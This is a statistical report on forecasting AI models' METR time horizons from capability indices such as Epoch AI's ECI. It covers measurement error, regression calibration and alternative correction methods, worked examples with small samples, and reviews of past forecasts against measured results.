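log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

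Here p is the probability of success, t the human time, α the model's ability, β a slope common to all models, and f the spline, which they required never to fall as tasks get longer. A second version also gives each task its own difficulty, so two tasks of the same length can differ.

Nguyen and Fithian found that task difficulty barely rises between lengths of 2 and 30 minutes and climbs almost in a straight line elsewhere. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They checked the curves by predicting results on task families left out of the fitting. Both versions beat a straight-line baseline on all 12 measures, although for most individual models the improvement could be due to chance.

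Where f is flatter, the same error in ability causes a larger error in the log horizon. Suppose f rises by 1 per doubling of the horizon over most of its range, but by only 0.25 per doubling from 2 to 30 minutes. That stretch covers 3.9 doublings, but crossing it takes only about as much extra ability as one doubling elsewhere. An error in ability that would shift a long horizon by a quarter of a doubling would shift a ten-minute horizon by a full doubling. The curve that best fits these revised horizons to capability scores would then bend, and a straight line fitted across the bend would give the wrong slope for later models.

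Most of this problem doesn't affect METR's published horizons, because they behave like a general ability score expressed in minutes. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their estimates of each model's ability, the results matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). A forecaster can still predict the published number from another ability score, but a model with a published horizon of ten minutes may not succeed on half of ten-minute tasks. For the strongest models, whose horizons are well beyond the flat stretch, the different curves nearly coincide.

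### Longer tasks since November 2026

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the expanded suite as nearly saturated, and the November update extended its range. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. That is well above the 16 hours at which METR considered its previous suite unreliable.

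Adding longer tasks doesn't guarantee a more precise estimate. Newsroom America describes the added tasks as *estimated* to take humans far longer than the old ones. Timing people on such tasks is difficult because, as Lee calculates, one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers could spare the weeks. If estimates for the new tasks are as rough as METR's earlier ones, a task listed at 40 hours has an 80% chance of taking between 10 and 160 hours. Using many tasks of this length would average out the random part of that error, but wouldn't help if experts consistently overestimate how long such projects take.

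Nguyen and Fithian warn that the rise in difficulty with human time could flatten or steepen again beyond the range of the old suite, and that a straight-line fit would not reveal the change.

The update also includes open-ended tasks that people grade. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the evaluations useful. If every model fails a task, it provides no information about which model is better.

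### The error in the ECI

Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval for nearly every ECI score, so we can estimate the reliability ratio λ, the share of the variation in scores that reflects true differences. Opus 4.6 scores 154.98, with an interval from 153.30 to 156.55. In a bell curve, 90% of the values fall in a range 3.29 standard deviations wide, so the error has a standard deviation of 3.25 / 3.29, or about 1 point. At 5 points per doubling, that equals 0.2 doublings, about a fifth of the error in the same model's time horizon. So when forecasters predict time horizons from the ECI, most of the measurement error for the strongest models is in the outcome, where it widens the scatter but does not flatten the slope.

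For each group, var(e) is the average of the squared errors, and λ is 1 − var(e) / var(W), where var(W) is the variance of the group's measured scores. The table uses Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026.

| Group | Number of models | Standard deviation of scores | Typical error | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models released since January 2023 | 230 | 21.2 | 3.5 | 0.97 |
| Best model from each of eight leading developers | 8 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.74 |

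The typical error is smaller for the frontier models than for all models, but the frontier scores are so close together that error accounts for about a quarter of their variance (λ = 0.74), compared with 3% for all models (λ = 0.97). An error of 1.4 points would be negligible in the full group, where λ would be above 0.99. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 5.2 points more than Moonshot's Kimi K3, and the expected true lead is 5.0 points with a λ of 0.97 but 3.8 with a λ of 0.74. The 1.2-point difference between these estimates equals about a quarter of a doubling.

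The figure of 0.74 is rough. Eight scores are too few to estimate a variance precisely, so even if we knew the size of the error exactly, a 95% interval for λ would run from about 0.4 to 0.94. The estimate also depends on which models are included. The 19 models released in 2026 with scores of at least 155 give a λ of 0.60, but this is probably too low, because including only models above a minimum measured score narrows the spread of scores without changing the error in each one.

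The calculation also assumes that errors follow a bell curve and are unrelated to true capability. Some intervals are clearly lopsided. The one for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which scored 143.8, extends 3 points down and 14 points up. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two fixed points of the scale, have no interval, so the calculation includes them in the variance of the scores but not in the average error.

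Treating all of the error as independent between models may make λ too low. Intervals tend to widen with distance from the two fixed models. GPT-5.1, which scores almost the same as GPT-5, has an interval 2.3 points wide, while Fable 5's is 6.4 points wide. Some of this extra width probably comes from uncertainty about how far the scale stretches above GPT-5, and an error there would move all of the current leaders up or down together. If the eight models shared half of the error variance, that half would cancel when we compare them, and λ within the group would rise to 0.87.

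### Flawed questions

Benchmarks also contain mistakes, such as questions with wrong answers in the key. According to Lee, about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test that was once the standard benchmark for language models, have errors. A model that hasn't memorized the answer key can therefore hardly score above 93%. Leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and differences within that range may be noise.

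The same share of bad questions lowers a model's measured capability more at the top of a benchmark's scale than in the middle. Consider a benchmark with a slope of 0.21 per ECI point, on which 6.5% of the questions are flawed and every model is marked wrong on them. A model that answers half of the sound questions correctly scores 46.8% overall, which lowers its apparent capability by 0.6 points. A model that answers 96.3% of the sound questions correctly scores 90%, which lowers its apparent capability by 5 points. The effect on the ECI itself would be smaller, because other benchmarks also count towards it and some of the lost marks would be attributed to this benchmark being harder. Still, the flaws make strong models look more alike than they are, and a longer test with the same share of bad questions would not reduce this effect.

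Contaminated training data has the opposite effect, since a model that has seen the official answers can also reproduce the wrong ones. A score above the maximum a model could reach without seeing those answers therefore suggests contamination.

### Errors that all models share

Much of the uncertainty in time horizons comes from the choice of tasks and the human times, which are the same for every model. We can write a measured log horizon as

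measured = true + s + e

where s is an error common to all models tested on the suite and e is specific to one model. Suppose s has a standard deviation of 0.8 doublings and e has 0.5. Averaging over 26 models shrinks the second to 0.1 but leaves the first at 0.8, so the average horizon is hardly more certain than a single one. The difference between two models, on the other hand, does not contain s at all. Its error is √2 × 0.5, or about 0.7 doublings.

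Overlapping intervals do not show that two models are equally capable. In the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, someone apparently on METR's staff argues that differences between models are generally significant because the intervals mostly reflect uncertainty about the task suite. METR computes each model's interval separately, so readers can't check this claim from the published intervals alone.

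In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, including the random uncertainty in human times widened the intervals by only 14%, because errors on different tasks largely cancel. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor moves the logarithmic trend up or down without changing its slope. They could change more if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers, but ErnestScribbler had no data to test this.

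As long as the tasks and human times stay the same, s is constant and doesn't make a forecast of METR's next published number less accurate. A new task suite changes s. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models with earlier values, so anyone who uses the old estimates for the other 19 is fitting one line to two different measures.

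## How does regression calibration correct the forecast?

Regression calibration replaces each measured score with the expected true score given that measurement, then fits the forecasting line to these expected scores. Ross Prentice introduced it in 1982 for medical studies of the time until an event occurs. *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026) describes it as one of the most widely used corrections for error in a predictor.

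Medical researchers mostly use regression calibration to restore a slope that measurement error has flattened. It helps forecasters mainly when some scores are noisier than others. If all scores, old and new, are equally noisy and come from the same population, the calibrated forecast is identical to the uncorrected one.

### The calculation

The calculation starts with the variance of the measurement error. Nab, van Smeden and colleagues, who wrote a software package for such corrections, list four kinds of study that can supply it. A replicates study measures the same cases repeatedly and uses the disagreement between results. An internal validation study compares the measurement with the truth for some of the cases, and an external validation study makes the same comparison in a separate group. A calibration study compares the measurement with one from a better but still imperfect instrument.

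Nobody can observe an AI model's true capability, so strictly validating benchmark scores against it is impossible. Rerunning a benchmark measures only the random variation between runs, not the error from the choice of benchmarks. Published intervals are the most practical source for estimating the total error. A forecaster could also compare scores based on four or five benchmarks with the same models' scores after dozens more results. This would somewhat understate the error, because the later scores still include the early benchmarks.

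In a course on measurement error, Carroll and Ruppert (2002) use *transportability* to mean whether the error properties from one data set can be used for another. The error variance usually carries over better than the reliability ratio λ, which also depends on how varied the group is.

The next step is to subtract the average error variance from the variance of the measured scores:

var(T) = var(W) − average of sᵢ²

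Here W is the measured score, T is the true score, and sᵢ is the standard deviation of the error for model i. In the worked example, the measured scores have a variance of 20 and the error variance is 4, so the estimated variance of the true scores is 16. This estimate can be negative in a small sample, and analysts then usually set it to zero. Each model's corrected score is then the group's average, because the measured scores contain no detectable true differences.

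Each model's expected true score is

μ + λᵢ × (Wᵢ − μ), where λᵢ = var(T) / (var(T) + sᵢ²)

and μ is the mean of the population. This is a weighted average of the model's own score and the mean, with more weight on the score the more precise it is. Each model has its own λ. The same weighting can stabilize incident rates based on little use.

The forecaster then regresses the outcome on the expected true scores and applies the fitted line to the new model's expected true score. In the worked example, λ is 0.8 for every old model, so calibration moves their scores 20% closer to the mean and the slope rises from 0.16 to 0.20 doublings per point. If a new model with the same error scores 10 points above the mean, calibration reduces that lead to 8 points, but the steeper slope offsets the reduction and the forecast is still 1.6 doublings.

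Finally, the forecast's uncertainty has to include the uncertainty in the calibration itself, which the forecaster can estimate with a *bootstrap*. In each round, the forecaster resamples the old models with replacement, repeats every step from estimating the true variance to fitting the line, and records the forecast. Each round should also add a random draw for the new model's remaining measurement error and another for its residual. The middle 95% of the results from a few thousand rounds is the 95% prediction interval.

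The corrected slope's standard error should reflect uncertainty in both the regression and λ. Calculating λ once and resampling only the regression leaves out the uncertainty in λ. *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (Sondhi, 2026) gives formulas that combine the two. For a single predictor, suppose the uncorrected slope is 0.16 with a standard error of 0.04. Dividing by a known λ of 0.8 gives 0.20 with a standard error of 0.05. If λ has a standard error of 0.1, the corrected slope's standard error rises to about 0.056. The increase is small here but grows quickly as λ approaches zero.

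### A new model with fewer benchmark results

Suppose the new model has results on fewer benchmarks than the old ones, perhaps because its developer has changed which benchmarks it reports. Its score is still 10 points above the group's mean, but the error is now 4 points instead of 2. The true standard deviation in the population is still 4, so

λ = 16 / (16 + 16) = 0.5

The expected true lead is 5 points, so the forecast is 5 × 0.20, or 1.0 doubling. The uncorrected line still gives 1.6 doublings, because its discount suits the older, more precise scores and is too small for this one. If the average model has a horizon of two hours, the calibrated forecast is four hours and the uncorrected forecast is about six.

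The forecast is also less certain. Suppose that even with perfect scores the horizon would miss the line by 0.3 doublings, less than in earlier examples so that the effect is easier to see. Given the score, the true lead has a variance of (1 − λ) × 16. The variance of the forecast is therefore

0.3² + 0.20² × (1 − λ) × 16

When λ is 0.8, the variance is 0.218, which is a standard deviation of about 0.47 doublings. When λ is 0.5, the variance is 0.41 and the standard deviation is about 0.64 doublings, which gives a 95% interval from about 1 hour 40 minutes to 9 hours 30 minutes.

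A forecaster who takes the standard deviation from the old models' residuals will get 0.47, since those residuals already include the effect of the old error. An interval of that width, centred on 1.6 doublings, would contain the new model's horizon only about 68% of the time instead of 95%. The forecaster needs the new model's own error to calculate both the centre and the width. If the forecaster knows how noisy the new score is, calibrating it with its own λ addresses the miscalibration that Luijken and colleagues found with noisier new measurements.

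### Which mean to shrink towards

The formula gives the population mean a weight of 1 − λ, so the choice of mean matters more when the score is noisy. Suppose the new model belongs to a generation whose true scores average 8 points higher than the old group's, with the same spread. The table shows the result for three possible populations. All scores are relative to the old group's mean, and the measured score is 10 in every row.

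| Population | Mean | Variance of true scores | λ | Expected true lead | Forecast (doublings) | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old group | 0 | 16 | 0.5 | 5 | 1.0 | 4 h |
| Both generations, in equal numbers | 4 | 32 | 0.67 | 8 | 1.6 | 6.1 h |
| New generation | 8 | 16 | 0.5 | 9 | 1.8 | 7.0 h |

Pooling the generations raises λ because the difference between their means counts as true variation. The pooled scores no longer follow a single bell curve, so the formula is only an approximation in that row. A forecaster who considers both generations equally likely before seeing the score can do slightly better. A score of 10 is much more typical of the new generation, so it raises the probability of that generation from 50% to about 82%. Weighting 5 and 9 points by the two probabilities gives 8.3 points, or a forecast of 1.65 doublings.

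The right population is especially unclear for a record-breaking model. Its own generation may consist of only one or two models, and older models are a poor guide if the field is advancing. The forecaster can instead extend the trend in past scores to the new model's release date and shrink towards that. With a λ of 0.5, the calibrated score then keeps only half of the model's lead over the trend. This is right on average for models with scores this noisy, but it will understate the occasional true breakthrough. The forecaster should also choose the population before seeing the score, since a high score makes it tempting to pick a population with a high mean.

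More benchmark results reduce the problem. If the error falls from 4 points to 2 and the score stays at 10, the forecast is 1.6 doublings for the old group and 1.92 for the new generation. The gap shrinks from 0.8 doublings to about 0.3.

If the regression includes the release date as well as the score, λ must be based on the variation in true scores among models released at the same time. Jerzak and Jessee (2026) give the general formula in *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors*, where var(T) becomes the variance left after accounting for the other predictors. In a simulation from *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, blood pressure rises steeply with age. The overall reliability of the readings is 0.98, but the slope after adjusting for age still shrinks to 0.625 of its true value. Capability scores that rise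 year after year can look similarly reliable, even if they are poor at separating models released in the same month.

### When the method is exact

For a straight-line relationship, regression calibration gives the right slope in large samples if two conditions hold. The errors must be unrelated to the outcome once the true score is known, and the expected true score must be a straight-line function of the measured one. The second condition holds when true scores and errors both follow bell curves. Otherwise, the formula gives the best straight-line approximation. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* adds that the spread around the calibration line should be constant, which often requires taking logarithms.

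When the relationship is curved, the forecaster must average the curve over the possible true scores. *Methods for adjusting for covariate measurement error in flexible modelling* (2026) defines regression calibration as substituting the expected value of the function, not the function of the expected value. In the example, the noisy model's true lead has an expected value of 5 points and a remaining variance of 8. If the outcome depends on the square of the true lead, the correct value to substitute is the expected square, 25 + 8 = 33, rather than 25, the square of the expected lead.

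The method is only approximate for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a release leads to a serious incident. Sondhi explains that its accuracy depends on how sharply the relationship curves and how large the error is. When the outcome is the time until a first serious incident, the riskiest systems drop out of the comparison first, so the relationship between measured and true risk among the remaining systems changes over time. A calibration based on the original group therefore gradually becomes wrong. According to *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates*, the method compares well with some of its rivals for time-to-event outcomes when the association and the error are moderate and events are rare.

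### Calibrated capability scores in practice

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) applied regression calibration to a large set of AI capability scores in a study of how fast the quality-adjusted price of AI services has fallen. Some models had far more benchmark results than others, and a forecaster's scores have the same problem. The paper's outcome is a price, so it does not test whether calibration improves forecasts.

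Zhu estimated the capability of 782 models from 4,605 benchmark scores, using a method similar to Epoch AI's. The standard errors range from 0.033 to 3.337, with a median of 0.135. In the main version, Zhu shrinks each score towards the average of the models that first appeared in the price data in the same month. The variance of true capability around those averages is 0.275, so λ is above 0.99 for the most precise score, 0.94 for one with the median standard error and 0.02 for the least precise. Calibration therefore barely changes most scores but moves the least precise ones almost all the way to their monthly average.

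To measure the fall in price, Zhu regresses the logarithm of the price on capability and on the month. The slope on capability, or gradient, determines how large a price fall each improvement in the models on sale is equivalent to. Zhu compares regression calibration with two other methods. One treats the raw capability estimates as exact. The other replaces each estimate with 20 random draws, called *plausible values*, from the range consistent with the model's benchmark results, and averages the results.

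| Treatment of error | Median gradient | Annual fall in log price (95% interval) | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible values | 0.56 | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 40% |
| Regression calibration | 0.82 | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 53% |
| Raw estimates | 1.00 | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 59% |

Plausible values give the lowest figure because Zhu drew them from the benchmark results without using the prices. Each draw adds noise to an already noisy score, which flattens the slope further. Jerzak and Jessee found the same problem when they used political knowledge to predict how strongly 3,059 surveyed Americans see voting as a duty. Ignoring the measurement error gave a slope of 0.42, while random draws made without the outcome gave 0.20. Their reference method, a joint model of the knowledge questions and the outcome, gave 0.67. A forecaster who fits the line to such random draws will do worse than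 one who ignores the error.

Calibration lowered Zhu's gradient from 1.00 to 0.82, which is surprising because correcting for attenuation should make a slope steeper. One possible explanation is that estimates for weaker models are noisier. Zhu finds a median standard error of 0.187 in the weakest fifth of models and 0.084 in the strongest fifth, because weaker models have fewer benchmark results. Calibration pulls the estimate for a weak, cheap, rarely tested model up towards the average for its month, which makes cheap models look more capable than they probably are and flattens the gradient. A forecaster would make the same mistake by shrinking the estimate for a small developer's model towards a mean dominated by well-tested flagships.

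The result also depends on the mean towards which the scores are shrunk. The annual fall in log price was 0.79 when Zhu used a trend over time and 0.63 with a single mean for all models, compared with 0.75 for the monthly averages. Zhu calibrated the scores once, before the bootstrap, so none of these intervals includes the uncertainty in λ. Zhu added regression calibration after the first version of the paper, drawing on *STRATOS guidance document on measurement error and misclassification of variables* (Keogh, Shaw and colleagues, 2020). Zhu does not claim to know which treatment is correct.

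The choice of benchmarks mattered at least as much. Zhu flagged six of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models because their scores behaved differently across release years in a way that could reflect contaminated training data. Without these six, the order of the models was almost the same (a rank correlation of 0.998), but the annual fall shrank to between 0.34 and 0.38 under all three treatments. Regression calibration corrects for random error in individual scores, but it can't show whether the distances between models on the scale are right, and those distances determine the slope of a forecasting line.

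### Alternatives

Several other methods estimate the slope that relates the outcome to the true score. With any of them, a forecaster still has to convert the new model's measured score into an expected true score before applying the corrected slope.

| Method | What it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Regression calibration | Error variance for each score; the population mean and variance | Wrong population; very low λ in a small sample |
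| Deming regression | Ratio of the error variances of outcome and indicator | The ratio omits the outcome's own scatter around the line |
| SIMEX | Error variance; a curve for extrapolation | Low λ |
| Split-sample or instrumental-variable estimate | Two scores per model with independent errors | Shared errors; weakly related scores |
| Joint Bayesian model | A full model of scores, true values and outcomes, with priors | Wrong model, or priors that dominate the data |

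*Deming regression* allows for error in both variables when it fits the line. Ordinary regression minimizes the vertical distances between the points and the line, whereas Deming regression also counts horizontal distances, weighted by the ratio

δ = error variance of the outcome / error variance of the indicator

If S_xx and S_yy are the variances of the indicator and the outcome, and S_xy is their covariance, the slope is

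[S_yy − δS_xx + √((S_yy − δS_xx)² + 4δS_xy²)] / (2S_xy)

Clinical chemists use Deming regression to compare two instruments that measure the same substance, where any deviation from the line is measurement error. Time horizons also deviate from the line for other reasons, so δ, the ratio of the horizon's error variance to the indicator's, has to include that extra variation. Suppose horizons would deviate from the line with a standard deviation of 1 doubling even if measurement were perfect, the test adds an error of 0.5 doublings, and the indicator has an error of 2 points. Then δ is (1 + 0.25) / 4, and the formula gives the true slope of 0.20. A forecaster who counts only the test's error would use 0.25 / 4 and get a slope of 0.37.

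*SIMEX*, short for simulation-extrapolation, estimates what the slope would be without error in the scores by adding more error and measuring how the slope changes. The forecaster adds random noise to the scores, typically with 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times the original error variance, and refits the line many times at each level. The forecaster then fits a curve to the average slopes and extends it back to zero error to get the corrected slope. METR used this approach to estimate the effect of noisy human task times.

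The result depends on the shape of the curve. In the worked example, the slope falls from 0.160 to 0.145, 0.133, 0.123 and 0.114 as the noise increases. A quadratic curve fitted to these values gives 0.194 at zero error, close to the true 0.20. If all the old scores had an error of 4 points (λ = 0.5), the same procedure would give only 0.15.

In both simulations and real data, SIMEX corrects too little when measurements are unreliable. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* generated 5,000 data sets for each of many scenarios. The median bias was 1.4% for regression calibration and −12.8% for SIMEX, which was biased whenever reliability was below 0.8. The paper also estimates how blood pressure relates to a marker of kidney function in two groups. In the general population, where a reading's reliability is 0.95, both methods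 raise the slope from 0.87 to 0.93. Among pregnant women, where reliability is about 0.6, regression calibration raises the slope from 1.18 to 2.04, but SIMEX raises it only to 1.67. *Generalizations to Corrections for the Effects of Measurement Error* (2021) extends both methods to repeated measurements with different error properties, but reports that the extended SIMEX could be unstable on data from a long-running heart study.

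Two independent measurements of each model make it possible to correct the slope without knowing the error variance. A forecaster can divide the benchmarks into two halves and compute a score from each. The halves agree only because they reflect the same true capability, so their covariance estimates var(T), and

slope = cov(outcome, second score) / cov(first score, second score)

Economists call the second score an *instrumental variable*. If each half has an error variance of 8, twice that of the full score, the expected slope in the example is 3.2 / 16, or 0.20. The correlation between the halves, 16 / 24 or 0.67, can also be used to check published error estimates. It implies a λ of 0.8 for the full score if the two halves are equally precise.

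Shared errors undermine this approach. If the errors in the two halves had a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because training data contained answers to benchmarks in both, the covariance between the halves' scores would rise to 20 and the formula would give a slope of only 0.16. The full score would have an error variance of 6 and an uncorrected slope of about 0.145, so the correction would remove only about a quarter of the bias, and a forecaster could not detect this from the data. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (Canen and Enamorado, 2026), which uses split samples to correct measures that AI systems extract from text, also lists unshared errors and a large data set as the main requirements. One of its applications uses over half a million speeches in the German parliament, for which the correction increased most of the estimated effects by 50–100%.

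Researchers often rescale estimated abilities to a standard deviation of 1, which removes the extra spread caused by measurement error. According to Jerzak and Jessee, the slope then shrinks by a factor of √λ instead of λ, so the instrumental-variable formula overcorrects. In their survey, the formula gave a slope of 1.14, while the joint model gave 0.67 and their own correction for the rescaling gave 0.62. A forecaster who splits the benchmarks should therefore put both halves on the same fixed scale instead of standardizing each one separately.

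A *joint Bayesian model* fits three equations together: how true capability produces the measured scores, how it varies between models, and how it affects the outcome. It also needs *priors*, which are probability distributions for the unknown quantities before the model uses the data. The model can give each score its own error and automatically include the uncertainty about λ in the forecast. However, the forecaster has to specify all three equations, and a mistake in one can distort the others.

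### Samples of 8 to 25 models

Most studies of these methods use hundreds or thousands of cases, but a forecaster may have only 8 to 25 models with both a capability score and a time horizon. Nab (2023), in *Correction methods for measurement error in epidemiologic research*, tested regression calibration on samples this small. With 20 cases, a reliability of 0.3 and a lot of scatter in the outcome, the average squared error was 211 for the corrected slope and 6 for the uncorrected one. With 25 cases, the correction made the slope less accurate whenever the reliability was 0.3 or lower, and made little difference when it was 0.9 or higher.

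Regression calibration is unreliable when it divides by an uncertain number close to zero. In an example from Nab, researchers measured people's energy use with both a wearable sensor and a questionnaire. The sensor data gave a slope of 3.2 percentage points of lean body mass per additional 1,000 kilocalories used a day. The questionnaire data gave a slope of −0.7, and their correlation with the sensor data was only 0.10. Regression calibration changed −0.7 to −18.7, with a bootstrap interval from −270 to 217, which is wide enough to show that the estimate is useless.

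For the frontier models of 2026, λ was about 0.74, so the danger is less extreme. Even so, correcting the slope may not be worthwhile. The worked example assumes a known λ of 0.8 and horizons that would miss the line by 1 doubling even if scores were perfect. Under those assumptions, the corrected slope has a lower average squared error than the uncorrected one only once the sample reaches just over 20 models. In smaller samples, the extra variance from dividing by λ outweighs the bias it removes.

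A forecast is more robust than a slope, because λ appears in it twice. When the new model has the same error as the old ones, the two cancel, and a bad estimate of λ does no harm. When the new model has a different error, the calibrated forecast equals the uncorrected one multiplied by

var(W) / (var(W) + s_new² − s_old²)

where var(W) is the variance of the old models' measured scores. For the noisy model this is 20 / (20 + 16 − 4), or 0.625, which turns 1.6 doublings into 1.0. When the new score is noisier, the denominator is always larger than the numerator, so the correction cannot explode.

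The correction is still imprecise. If eight models have a measured variance of 20, a 95% interval for the population's variance runs from about 9 to 83. The multiplier could then be from 0.42 to 0.87, and the forecast from 0.7 to 1.4 doublings, even if the slope of 0.16 were exactly right. With 25 models, the forecast range narrows to 0.8 to 1.2 doublings.

The slope is usually the larger source of error. With eight models and a scatter of 1 doubling, its standard error is about 0.09, which makes the uncorrected forecast uncertain by 0.9 doublings at 10 points above the mean. Calibration can improve the forecast considerably, even when the correction is hardly worth making for the slope, because it pulls the forecast back towards the average, where the data are. If λ is known, calibration reduces the typical error in the central forecast for the noisy model from about 1.1 doublings to about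 0.7.

The correction is riskier when the new model's score is more precise than the old ones, because the multiplier is then above 1 and its denominator can approach zero. If the old scores have an error of 4 points, equal to the standard deviation of the true scores, the measured variance in a sample of eight models has about a one-in-six chance of being smaller than the error variance alone. Subtracting the error variance then leaves no true variance to calibrate with.

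The alternatives need even more data. With eight models and a true correlation of 0.67 between two half-scores, an estimate of 0.67 would have a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.9, so the instrumental-variable formula might divide by a number close to zero. With 25 models, the interval is about 0.4 to 0.8. *Regression calibration to correct correlated errors in outcome and exposure* (2018) allows for shared errors but needs repeated measurements to estimate them. Its simulations showed some bias when 25 cases had repeated measurements and much less when 50 did. SIMEX slopes vary slightly less than those from regression calibration, but with 125 cases and a reliability of 0.625, both methods had larger squared errors than the uncorrected slope.

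For 8 to 25 models, a joint Bayesian model is the best choice if the forecaster has useful outside information, such as the spread of true scores in earlier generations. With so few models, the priors strongly affect the forecast, so the forecaster should repeat the calculation with other reasonable priors. A simpler option is to use published standard errors for the calibration and report the forecast for several values of the population mean and variance. In the example with the noisy model, changing the mean alone moved the forecast from 1.0 to 1.8 doublings, a wider range than sampling uncertainty in the multiplier produced with eight models.

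## How well does one capability score predict another?

A few published forecasts used capability indices to predict METR time horizons before METR released its results, and they typically missed by a factor of about 1.5. The December 2025 forecasts also put three models, released within four weeks of each other, in the wrong order. This accuracy is worse than one would expect from the R² values reported with such forecasts, which range from 0.85 to above 0.99. Much of the correlation arises because newer models do better than older ones on almost every test.

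### From an index score to a time horizon

The line that Ho and colleagues fitted is

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

where C is a model's capability on the paper's original scale. GPT-4 has a C of 1.60, which gives 3.8 minutes, and GPT-5 has 2.65, which gives about three hours. (METR's own figure for GPT-5 was then 2 hours 17 minutes.) The horizon doubles whenever C rises by ln 2 / 3.69, or 0.19. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on this scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so a doubling takes about 4.5 ECI points. This is close to Epoch AI's rule of 5 points per doubling.

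Naam applies the 5-point rule to the 80% horizon. The rule can hold for both the 50% and 80% horizons only if the ratio between them stays constant, and recently it has not. In METR's corrected data, the 50% horizon is about 4 times the 80% horizon for Gemini 3 Pro, 5 times for GPT-5.2 and 10 times for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 has twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2, but their 80% horizons are nearly equal, at 70 and 66 minutes respectively.

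Single benchmarks predict the horizon less well than the index does. Of the 38 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used, only 18 shared at least five models with METR's data, and their median R² was 0.62. GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, reached 0.75. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², which means it predicted the horizon worse than guessing the average would. This is odd because SWE-bench Verified consists of real software repairs, which resemble METR's tasks more than GPQA Diamond's questions do.

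Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, had more models and found an R² of 0.86 for SWE-bench Verified, measured on the same 14 models used to fit the line. When Donahue left out each model in turn and predicted its horizon from the others, the median error was 40%. For BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark, the R² was 0.97 on four models and the median error was 28%. For one new model, the horizons predicted from six benchmarks ranged from 5.4 to 18.1 hours. An index averages over such differences. With scores from an index of the same kind as the ECI, Donahue's median error fell to 22% for all 19 models in the data and 9% for the 14 newest.

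### Three models in December 2025

In December 2025, Epoch AI used the ECI to predict the time horizons of three models. Mordi, in *Epoch Data Shows Gemini 3 Pro Leads with 4.9-Hour Time Horizon*, reports predictions of 4.9 hours for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 2.6 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, based on a fitted line with an R² of 0.92. Dan (2025) lists the same numbers in *2025-12-14 Daily Ai News*, so they were public five days before METR published the first of the three measured time horizons.

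That result was Opus 4.5's time horizon, which The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives as 4 hours 49 minutes. This was almost twice the prediction and the longest horizon METR had measured until then. Epoch AI had expected Gemini 3 Pro to come first of the three models and Opus 4.5 last, but METR's corrected values are 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2, 4.9 for Opus 4.5 and 3.7 for Gemini 3 Pro.

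METR changed its task suite between the forecasts and two of the results, so those comparisons are less exact. The change, together with the correction of March 2026, raised GPT-5's horizon from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 23 minutes but barely changed Opus 4.5's. If GPT-5's increase also applies to the forecasts for the other two models, the forecast for GPT-5.2 becomes 5.2 hours, which is close to the measured value, and the one for Gemini 3 Pro becomes 7.3 hours, nearly twice the measured value. The forecast for Opus 4.5 missed on the old suite, so the change cannot explain that error.

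It would have been more accurate to assume that all three new models would match GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the last model METR had measured before these forecasts, whose corrected horizon is 3.7 hours. That assumption would have missed by factors of 1.0, 1.6 and 1.3, compared with 1.3, 1.7 and 1.9 for the index. Three models are too few to show that the index is useless for this purpose, but there is no sign that it helped.

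The index has changed since the December predictions. At 5 points per doubling of the horizon, those predictions imply that Gemini 3 Pro led Opus 4.5 by about 4.5 points. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* gives later scores of 155 for GPT-5.2, 153 for Gemini 3 Pro and 152 for Opus 4.5, which reduces that lead to 1 point. Starting from GPT-5's corrected horizon, the 5-point rule applied to these scores predicts horizons of 6.8, 5.1 and 4.5 hours, and the largest miss is a factor of 1.4. A backtest with current scores would therefore make the rule look more accurate than its December predictions were.

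### Two models with few published scores

In February 2026 a forecaster tried to predict the horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex within days of their release. Few established benchmarks had results for either model, so the forecaster added four newer ones to Epoch AI's data, refitted the index, and related it to the horizons of eight recent models, giving more weight to the most capable. This gave four results for Opus 4.6 and three for Codex. Both had results on only one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Codex scored 65% and Opus 63%.

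The regression predicted a horizon for Codex close to 8.7 hours, the average guess of the forecaster's social media followers. For Opus 4.6, it predicted far more than the followers' average of 7.9 hours, mainly because Anthropic had published a very high score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles rated the hardest benchmark in the index. The forecaster suspected that both developers had published their best results. Setting the regression aside, the forecaster guessed 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 for Codex. METR's corrected values are 12.0 hours for Opus and 5.8 for Codex.

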